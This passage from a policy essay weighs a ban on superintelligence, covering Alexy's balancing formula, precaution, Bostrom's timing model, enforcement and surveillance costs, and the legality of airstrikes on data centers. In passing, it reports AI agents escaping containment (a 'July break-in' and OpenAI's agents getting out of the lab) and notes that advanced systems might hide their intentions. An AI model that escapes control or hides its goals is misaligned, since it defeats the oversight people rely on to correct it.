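The top line is for safety and the bottom line is for liberty. I1 is how seriously people's safety would suffer without the ban, and I2 is how seriously the ban interferes with liberty. W1 and W2 are the abstract weights of the two values, or how much each matters in general. R1 and R2 are the reliability of the evidence on each side. Alexy scores seriousness and weight as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Evidence scores 1 if it is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false. The ban is justified if the result is above 1 and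 unjustified if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, the two sides balance and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

Suppose a broad ban carries long prison sentences. The harm it is meant to prevent is as serious as any, so I1 is 4. W1 is also 4, because the value at stake is human life. A sceptic might give the evidence of danger, R1, only 1/4. Prison is a serious interference with liberty, so I2 is 4. Liberty in general might get a weight, W2, of 2, and R2 is 1 because nobody doubts that prison takes away liberty. Multiplying the three values on each side gives 4 for safety and 8 for liberty. Dividing 4 by 8 gives 0.5, so the ban fails.

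| Case | Safety | Liberty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban, weak evidence of danger | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 0.5, fails |
| Narrow rule, weak evidence of danger | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2, passes |
| Broad ban, plausible evidence of danger | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1, a tie |
| Broad ban that makes little difference, plausible evidence | 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 0.25, fails |

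Legislators can rescue the ban by reducing the interference, for example by requiring a licence for a handful of very large training runs and fining companies that train without one. If that lowers I2 to 1, the result rises to 2, even though the evidence is no better. Alternatively, researchers can improve the evidence. If they raise its reliability to 1/2, the broad ban reaches a tie, and Parliament may reasonably pass it or reject it.

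The last row shows how the balance depends on suitability. Lord Reed counts the importance of the aim only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". If a British ban would only move the work to California, people would be nearly as safe without it, so I1 falls to 1 and the broad ban fails badly, however frightening superintelligence is. Likewise, the narrow rule keeps its score of 2 only if it would prevent a catastrophe about as well as the broad ban would.

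Many lawyers dislike this arithmetic. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that weighing very different interests against each other is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Another objection is that the numbers can hide the judgement that produced them. Alexy's scale stops at 4, so the first row treats the death of everyone on Earth and the imprisonment of some researchers as equally serious. A supporter of the ban might reasonably give extinction 64 instead. Safety then comes to 64 × 4 × 1/4 = 64, the result is 8, and the same ban passes easily on the same evidence.

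It is also somewhat unclear where the probability of a catastrophe belongs. Reliability is about the quality of the evidence, and someone might have excellent evidence that a risk is small or poor evidence that it is large. A 10% chance of extinction and a 0.01% chance could both score 1/4 for reliability, although the first is a thousand times the second.

Alexy would answer that the numbers only stand for judgements, and that people still have to argue for each one. Used that way, the formula helps people see where they disagree. An MP who supports the ban and one who opposes it may find that they disagree only about the reliability of the evidence, so they can stop arguing about the value of liberty. But a score of 0.5 does not prove that a law is unjust.

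### Acting on an uncertain catastrophe

Alexy also thought that the more a law interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis must be. This is a good rule for most criminal laws, since nobody should go to prison under a law based on a guess. But it works badly for laws meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because we could not learn from the catastrophe afterwards.

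The usual remedy is some kind of *precautionary principle*. Its strong form forbids anything that might be dangerous until somebody proves it safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized this in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions can be dangerous too. Under the strong form, a legislature could not approve the heart drug, because it might damage people's livers, or ban it, because some patients might die of heart attacks without it.

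Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. If nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes, it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as that option isn't ruinously expensive and doesn't risk a catastrophe of its own. Superintelligence seems to be the sort of case he had in mind, since people could probably recover from a mistaken ban.

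The best reply, from Kaplan's essay, is that a ban could be catastrophic too. Advanced AI might design a universal vaccine or help to deflect an asteroid, and humanity might die out because it had banned the tool that would have saved it. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million, so asteroids are a poor reason to hurry, though pandemics are a better one. But Kaplan reports that his colleagues at Stanford are already speeding up their research with today's AI, which he says is nowhere near superintelligence. His examples therefore count heavily against a ban that covers current systems, but much less against one that exempts them.

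A different worry is that precaution of this kind could justify almost anything. Suppose somebody claims that a new toaster has a one in 10 billion chance of ending humanity. If humanity survives, perhaps 10 million billion people will live in the future, so the toaster causes an expected loss of a million lives. By this reasoning, the government must ban it. Yudkowsky, who himself supports a ban on advanced AI, named this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an unarmed thief who gets your wallet by threatening a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Any principle that requires you to hand over the wallet must be mistaken in some way.

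Supporters of a ban reply that the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. A 5% chance is worrying even without counting trillions of future people.

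These figures are opinions that nobody can check against past cases. Marcus suspects that some of the talk is marketing, and he does not worry much about extinction himself, because he thinks humans are too diverse and resilient. But an MP would need to be very confident that the sceptics are right to treat the risk as negligible. Suppose an MP thinks it 90% likely that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.1%, and 10% likely that the worried researchers are right and the risk is 10%. The MP's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, which is roughly one in 90.

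The thief could also use this method by sounding certain and hoping for a little trust, so the MP has to examine the worried researchers' reasons as well as their numbers. Those reasons are debatable, but they are much better than the thief's, and the July break-in showed that one of them is true, namely that AI agents are hard to contain.

But the MP is voting on a ban, so the question is how much the ban would reduce the risk. If it lowered the MP's estimate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, that would still mean 800,000 expected deaths avoided among 8 billion people. That arithmetic would justify imprisoning every AI researcher in Britain. The calculation begins to resemble the one about the toaster, because almost any measure could plausibly reduce the risk by a hundredth of a point, and nobody could detect the difference. Supporters can show that the danger is not tiny, but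 to justify a particular ban they also have to explain how it would noticeably reduce the danger, and for a ban in one country that is harder to show.

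## What an enforced ban costs

An MP who believes that a ban would noticeably reduce the danger still has to know its drawbacks. People would miss some of the benefits of more capable AI, or wait longer for them. Governments would have to pay for inspectors and police. Inspections would intrude on some people's privacy and freedom, and officials might abuse their new powers or never give them up. Nobody seems to have produced a reliable total for any of these drawbacks, although researchers have published some useful partial figures.

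### The benefits people would lose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, called the Sanders and Casar bill "a profound mistake" when they announced it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower prices for families. He argued that the benefits of AI are "already tangible", while many of the worst risks are speculative. Like Gary Marcus, Castro expects China to carry on and take the lead.

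The tangible benefits, like Jerry Kaplan's examples from Stanford, count mainly against a ban that covers today's systems. Any medical benefit from superintelligence is as speculative as the harm it might do.

MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI. Article VII of another draft treaty, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets factories keep making AI chips so that the world can benefit from them. People would lose much more under S. 5493, because it may outlaw models they already use, and its pause would stop developers from training better ones. A broad ban could also forbid future systems that might design drugs far better than current models while posing little danger. No one seems to have estimated these losses in lives or money.

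### Bostrom's case for building it fairly soon

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to publicise the danger, has made the most ambitious attempt to count the lost benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only people who are already alive.

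In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is x, building it now gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the maximum acceptable risk would be 33%.

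Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. The result also depends on caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, their 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years only about 33. The acceptable risk then falls to about 44%.

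Governments can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. These are some of the waiting times recommended in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discount for the future:

| Risk of disaster if built today | Risk never falls | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build now | Build now | 7 months |
| 20% | Build now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
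| 50% | Build now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | Never build | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

If the risk of disaster starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and only a fifth of them would have died in the disaster anyway, so about 2% of people die who would have survived without the wait. The gain and the loss nearly balance, which is why the recommended wait is so short.

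However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It sets the death rate at one person in 40 a year, or about 205 million people, so that people live an average of 40 more years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. At the real death rate, waiting would remain worthwhile for several years in this example instead of eight months.

In later versions of the model, safety research goes fastest once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. Bostrom therefore advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. Neither bill would allow this, because both would stop developers before they had such a system. Supporters of the bills can reply that such a system might get out of the laboratory while people studied it, as OpenAI's agents did.

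Bostrom also points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from developing advanced AI quickly, while the young and healthy can more easily wait. A ban's burdens would therefore fall partly on people who are already dying, and Aquinas would ask whether that was fair.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the paper's calculation in favour of speed and forget everything it leaves out. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only the interests of existing people, but that this was one part of a more complicated view and worth examining by itself. The paper supports no particular policy, but it does show that waiting until AI is safe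 has a downside, which supporters of a ban sometimes forget.

### How long a delay is worth it

A simpler calculation with illustrative figures shows the trade-off. Suppose a ban cuts the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that each year of delay leads to 6 million deaths, about a tenth of the annual total, from diseases that superintelligence would have cured. Dividing 82 by 6 gives nearly 14, so the ban saves more lives than are lost to the delay if it lasts less than about 14 years.

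| Assumption | Lives saved | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 82 million | 6 million | 14 years |
| The ban works only half the time | 41 million | 6 million | 7 years |
| The ban cuts the risk by a hundredth of a point | 820,000 | 6 million | 7 weeks |
| Superintelligence would prevent every death | 82 million | 62 million | 16 months |
| 10 million billion future people also count | 100 trillion | 6 million | 17 million years |

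The second row assumes that people bear the full delay even when the ban fails to protect them. If the ban failed because another country safely built a superintelligence, the cures would arrive early and the ban would do less harm.

The calculation also counts all deaths equally. A delay in curing cancer mostly harms older people, who might each lose 10 years of life, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of deaths moves the break-even point from 14 years to about 55. But if superintelligence would also have cured ageing, both groups would lose centuries, and the break-even point would return to about 14 years.

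The number of future people makes by far the biggest difference. The last row uses the same population as the toaster example and shares its weakness. Bostrom made a similar argument two decades ago. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) reports Bostrom's conclusion that a delay of over 10 million years might be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this treats living people as replaceable and assumes that our descendants would build an equally good civilisation after waiting that long. Someone who rejects the 17 million years can still care about future generations, but has to decide how much they count.

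These rows show why supporters of a permanent ban need different assumptions from supporters of a pause. If only living people count, a ban that lasts long enough will run past almost any break-even point. The rows don't show whether a real ban would be worthwhile, because nobody knows the true figures.

### Paying for enforcement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists some of the expenses of checking compliance with a ban, including inspectors, extra security and less efficient AI services. The monitoring hardware would probably be cheap. One method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, which stops them from training a large model together but barely affects a text chatbot. Generating images requires exchanging much more data, so governments might have to block it, which would be expensive.

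Many organisations would have to deal with inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require any cluster of chips worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices to be kept in a monitored facility. A university or a medium-sized company can easily own chips worth more than that.

Watching researchers could cost far more than watching chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that a research ban would have to cover tens of thousands of researchers. The number could be as low as a few thousand if the ban covered only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it covered every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company.

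If each official watches 10 people and costs $200,000 a year, watching 50,000 researchers would take 5,000 officials and $1 billion a year. Watching 20 million people would take 2 million officials and $400 billion a year.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes a model by the economist Charles Jones, who found that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risks of AI. In some of his scenarios it should spend over 20%. These figures are estimates of what safety is worth, so they justify spending only on a ban that works. If Jones is even roughly right, the cost of inspecting data centers and watching a few tens of thousands of researchers is no reason to reject such a ban.

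Investors would lose much more than taxpayers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a researcher who worked on a treaty proposal compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to ban them, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. The gap is smaller than it looks, because sales and share prices measure different things and part of Nvidia's value would survive a ban that let companies keep running existing models. Still, no earlier treaty has restricted such a rich industry.

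### Does a ban need a police state?

Barnett argues that governments could keep up a long pause only with a worldwide police state. Computing gets cheaper every year, and researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less of it. Barnett estimated that 10^24 operations, which might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, cost about $1 million in 2023. If governments made computer hardware 10 times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. To stop researchers improving their methods, governments would have to police what people normally regard as free speech. Any country that broke an agreement to pause might become enormously rich.

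Supporters of a ban answer that Barnett is describing a distant future. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban that began now would not have to be particularly invasive, because training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It adds that treaties on nuclear weapons did not produce totalitarian governments. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise describes computing power as something governments can detect, restrict and measure, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy.

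The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes the same case in more detail in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He defends the chip rules in AI 2040, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI down together. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections. Alexander compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and patients but have not turned the country into a dictatorship. He thinks the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent and take chipmaking from being more tightly regulated than about half of American industries to more than about 95% of them. This is a guess, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how much such rules would restrict freedom.

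People could keep their phones and laptops. The plan's makers estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. But Alexander admits that the plan would take away some freedom. It would eventually ban the training of new open-weight models, so the hobbyist from the earlier example could keep using old ones but would never get a better one. Governments might also have to tax consumer electronics if production grew very quickly.

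Critics worry more about what inspectors could see inside the data centers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the same plan, points out that its monitoring would make it easy for governments to read almost anything people type to an AI. If people come to use AI to run businesses, plan election campaigns and ask about their health, the monitoring would expose most of their lives. For a limited share of consumer use, the plan guarantees that nobody stores the conversations, but a government could drop this protection and keep the monitoring. One of the plan's makers replied that the plan would still work if much more of the use were private, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives.

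A ban on training does not require anyone to read conversations. Inspectors mainly need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which inspectors see a data center's code temporarily, to learn what permitted activity looks like. Software then monitors the chips for unusual patterns of activity. If the method works, it protects privacy much better than letting inspectors read everything, though governments might still prefer full access because it would give them more information.

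Alexander also points out how much surveillance his readers already accept. OpenAI banned a user in Canada over messages about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police. The company did not tell them, and months later the user killed eight people. In January 2026, the Trump administration imposed its own checks on some buyers of AI chips, and almost nobody complained. These examples are good reasons not to treat chip inspections as uniquely sinister, but they are weaker reasons for letting governments see more, because nobody could opt out of a worldwide inspection system the way a user can leave a company.

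### How cheaper training would change enforcement

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The same page that calls a ban uninvasive also concedes that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and methods keep improving. It concludes that governments should stop that improvement now, while enforcement is still easy.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how enforcement gets harder as dangerous training needs fewer chips. Inspectors can keep watching chips they know about, and can track new ones fairly well because few companies make them. Enforcement is weakest against hidden data centers. About 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist, and public information links 15.7 million of them to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

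A facility with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centers that large. A facility with 1,000 H100s has chillers like those on a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that owners who tried hard could hide even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

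Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous training run needs 10,000 H100s today and that the number halves every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated for language models.

| Years from now | H100s needed | What inspectors would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | A data center with large cooling towers |
| 2 | 1,250 | A building with chillers like a hospital's |
| 4 | 160 | A container or two with ordinary air conditioning |
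| 6 | 20 | A few servers in a back room |
| 8 | 2 or 3 | One powerful computer in a house |

For the first couple of years, a government could enforce the ban by inspecting companies. By the sixth year it would have to search ordinary offices. By the eighth it could hardly enforce the ban without entering people's homes, which ControlAI's draft does not let its inspectors do without a warrant. Parliament would then have to choose between giving up the ban and dropping the warrant requirement.

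Governments could slow this down by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that an international agreement would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, every two years in the table would become 20. This would reduce future intrusion for most people but greatly increase it for researchers now. AI systems that do research make the outcome harder to predict. They need chips, which inspectors can monitor, but they would let a small secret team do the work of a large one.

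The bottom of the table resembles a situation Bostrom described in 2019. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that some future invention may make the destruction of civilisation very likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with each other. He imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the police would have to stop thousands of people without missing any.

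Bostrom's extreme example of such policing is a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything they record to computers that scan for suspicious behaviour, and officers can talk to the wearer or send the police. He calculated that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's GDP, so the world could afford it.

Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper describes what it would take to protect a vulnerable world and "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, treats his argument as a reason for such surveillance that other reasons might outweigh. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence doesn't require freedom tags today, but it might if people could build one at home. A legislator who votes for a permanent ban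 should consider what a later government would do in that case.

### Powers that governments might not give back

A pause can become permanent without anybody planning it. Barnett's examples include Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The suspension was meant to last three months but became part of Germany's complete exit from nuclear energy. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, but Barnett expects an AI pause to be harder to lift because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than 10 years, with no fixed end date.

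Bostrom thinks the danger of a pause depends on who carries it out. If the leading company slows down voluntarily, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if the campaign for it has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. It would also need a strong system of control, which might push the world towards totalitarianism. If a government exempted its own military, the work could continue with less public oversight and more attention to weapons.

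Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a ban is to lead to tyranny, but even a small chance could matter a lot. Suppose living under a permanent worldwide dictatorship is half as bad as dying. If a ban cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of such a dictatorship by the same amount, it would lose half its benefit, and the break-even point would fall from 14 years to 7.

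Governments can also abuse their powers on a much smaller scale. A minister might use the suspension notices in ControlAI's draft to punish a company for criticising the government, or might never lift a notice because nobody gets blamed for being too careful.

People who fear tyranny also have reason to fear an AI race without a ban. Alexander argues that if nobody slows AI down, one company may gain control of most of the economy, and its country's government may then take over the company or share its power. A ruler who controlled a superintelligence would not need the cooperation of soldiers or police officers, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. It is hard to say whether a ban or a race carries the greater risk of tyranny, but inspectors who count chips would have much less power than the owner of a superintelligence, and voters would have a better chance of taking that power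 away.

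## Using force against countries that refuse

Inspectors can count chips only in countries whose governments let them in. If one government refuses and its laboratories keep developing the banned AI, other governments have to decide how far they will go to stop them. Some supporters of a ban would accept bombing a data center.

### Why one holdout matters

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky groups dangerous products by who they can kill. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would usually leave the matter to them and the company. Cigarette smoke harms people nearby, so cities can make different rules and people can choose where to live. But a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet, and no national law can protect them. Yudkowsky says he raised this objection with people proposing a national moratorium on data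 centers, and that they later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

Many supporters of a ban hope that persuasion will be enough. Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that once leaders understand how dangerous the race is, fear of conflict with their rivals may be enough to make them keep an agreement.

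Browne is right that no government would want a machine that was certain to escape its control, but a government might think it could control its own. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are far too optimistic. However, the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, so a government could believe this without being ignorant or mad. A dictator who feared a coup might accept that risk to stay in power.

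### What Yudkowsky and Soares would do

In *TIME* in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if the country building it had never joined the agreement. He has since said this would apply to North Korea, which probably has around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, diplomats should first tell it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data center unless North Korea shut it down. If diplomacy failed, the two countries should destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because it would not survive the consequences, but he would accept the risk.

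Yudkowsky rejects any use of nuclear weapons and calls the taboo against using them first a great triumph. He is blunt about airstrikes because he thinks wars often start when one government misreads another's warnings. On one view of 1939, Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic language about Poland as a sign that it would not fight. Yudkowsky and Soares think that saving humanity could justify even a war, if the country that defied the ban chose to escalate.

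Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* sets rules for using force. Members should normally first try sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy facilities, whether or not the target country has joined the treaty. They may not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse for regime change. They must state publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and the treaty's executive council reviews the action afterwards.

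### What international law allows

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. The Charter of the United Nations binds nearly every state, and Article 2(4) forbids "the threat or use of force" against other countries. This prohibition has two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force to maintain or restore international peace.

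Suppose a member of the AI treaty secretly trains a forbidden system. The other members can impose sanctions on it for breaking the treaty, but the breach doesn't entitle them to bomb it. Its consent to Article XII when it joined probably doesn't either. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* lists consent as a ground on which force can be lawful, but the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and a government facing an attack has presumably withdrawn its consent.

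Cyprus offers an unhappy precedent for consent in advance. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" to restore the country's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included force.

Attacking a state that never signed the treaty is harder to justify. Treaty members may refuse to sell it chips, but they can lawfully bomb it only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The draft treaty therefore cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen. But training an AI system isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, because the developers are not aiming it at anyone and may expect it to help the whole world.

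A strike approved by the Security Council would have a much stronger legal basis. Article 42 of the Charter, quoted by the United Nations (2016), lets the Council act "by air, sea, or land forces" if it considers milder measures would be inadequate. The Council could use force even against a country outside the AI treaty, because UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. It could also make part of the ban binding on all states, just as it required them all in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

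But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI. So the Council might approve a strike on a weak country, but it could never approve one on the countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said it was defending itself against a future nuclear attack and had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would spread radiation over the city. Supporters of strikes on data centers argue similarly that they must act before dangerous AI exists.

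The UN Security Council rejected the argument. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, it condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, which international inspectors said were working. Israel had not joined the treaty, and the Council urged it to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, but the Council imposed no sanctions.

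Some people later concluded that Israel was right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, since Saddam Hussein did want a nuclear weapon. But the raid may have made him try harder to get one. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that it led Iraq to begin a larger weapons programme in secret, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. A government whose data center was bombed could likewise start again in secret.

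Yudkowsky and Soares cite a more recent precedent, the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes show that states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but their legality is disputed. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the American strikes and the Israeli ones before them were illegal, because Iran had made threats but had not launched an armed attack. Lawyers writing for Just Security see good reason to consider force against a distant threat unlawful, even though they accept that Iran was breaking its nuclear obligations. The opposite view, in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, depends on the claim that an Iranian attack was imminent.

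The earlier strike did not settle the matter. Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026) describes a new wave of American and Israeli attacks across Iran on 28 February 2026. Anyone who accepts one limited strike on a data center should expect that more may follow.

### Could an illegal strike be just?

Breaking the law can sometimes be right. Suppose a landowner lights a huge bonfire on a dry, windy day, just across the county line from the town with the fire ban. The town's firefighters have no authority there, but few people would blame them for crossing the line to put it out. Supporters of strikes see a state that builds superintelligence as being like that landowner. They argue that it is risking the lives of billions of foreigners who never agreed to it, and that sovereignty gives no government a right to do that. If the danger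 were certain and immediate, it would be hard to condemn a strike merely because one permanent member of the UN Security Council had vetoed it.

Firefighters, however, can see the fire. In IBA's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the lawyer Federica D'Alessandra says a strike on Iran might have been lawful as a "last window" response if Iran had been assembling a nuclear weapon at that moment. Nobody knows what the equivalent moment would be for AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who worked on MIRI's treaty proposal, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. This uncertainty is a good reason to slow development early, but using it to justify early military strikes is worrying because it would apply to almost any large training run.

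Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A country building superintelligence might meet the last two conditions but would usually fail the first, because its government would be reckless rather than hostile. Supporters of using force can fairly object to applying Walzer's test to AI, since recklessness can be just as deadly as hostility. But reckless governments are easier to persuade than hostile ones, which makes it more important to try every alternative to force first.

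The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty makes force a last resort, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since it also describes threats from superintelligence as exceptionally fast, members could claim that exception nearly every time. Article II makes mistakes more likely, because anyone who develops AI above the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to create a superintelligence. This would include a ministry that trained an oversized model to forecast the weather. Although it is reasonable to fine people on such a presumption, it is not reasonable to kill them.

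Technicians would probably be among those killed in a strike on a data center. The laws of war normally protect civilian staff, but UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* discusses how this protection becomes uncertain when a data center serves both military and civilian users. A strike could also cut off hospitals and banks that rely on the same building. The draft treaty requires attackers to limit such harm only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

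The risk of nuclear war depends on the target. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and leaving the data center running has some chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. The last column shows how high that second chance must be before the strike saves lives on average.

| Target | Deaths in a nuclear war | Expected deaths from the strike | Break-even chance of extinction |
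|---|---|---|---|
| A small nuclear power | 20 million | 2 million | 1 in 4,100 |
| A large nuclear power | 5 billion | 500 million | 1 in 16 |

The figure of 5 billion comes from Lili Xia and colleagues' 2022 estimate of deaths from famine after a war between the United States and Russia. The other figures are invented. If the strike would stop the project only half the time, the probabilities in the last column double.

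These numbers make Yudkowsky's North Korean example easier to defend than its critics might expect. But a threshold of 1 in 4,100 is so low that a nervous government could meet it with very poor evidence. Ten such strikes on nuclear powers, each with a 10% chance of starting a war, would have a 65% chance of starting at least one. To justify striking a large nuclear power, the attackers would need strong evidence about the particular data center they were targeting, not just a general belief that AI is dangerous.

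Some American strategists are already discussing strikes on China, even without a treaty. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes wants the United States to rehearse ways to stop China from developing AGI. His options include attacking data centers, which he admits could lead to full-scale war, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, replied that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and strike the American mainland.

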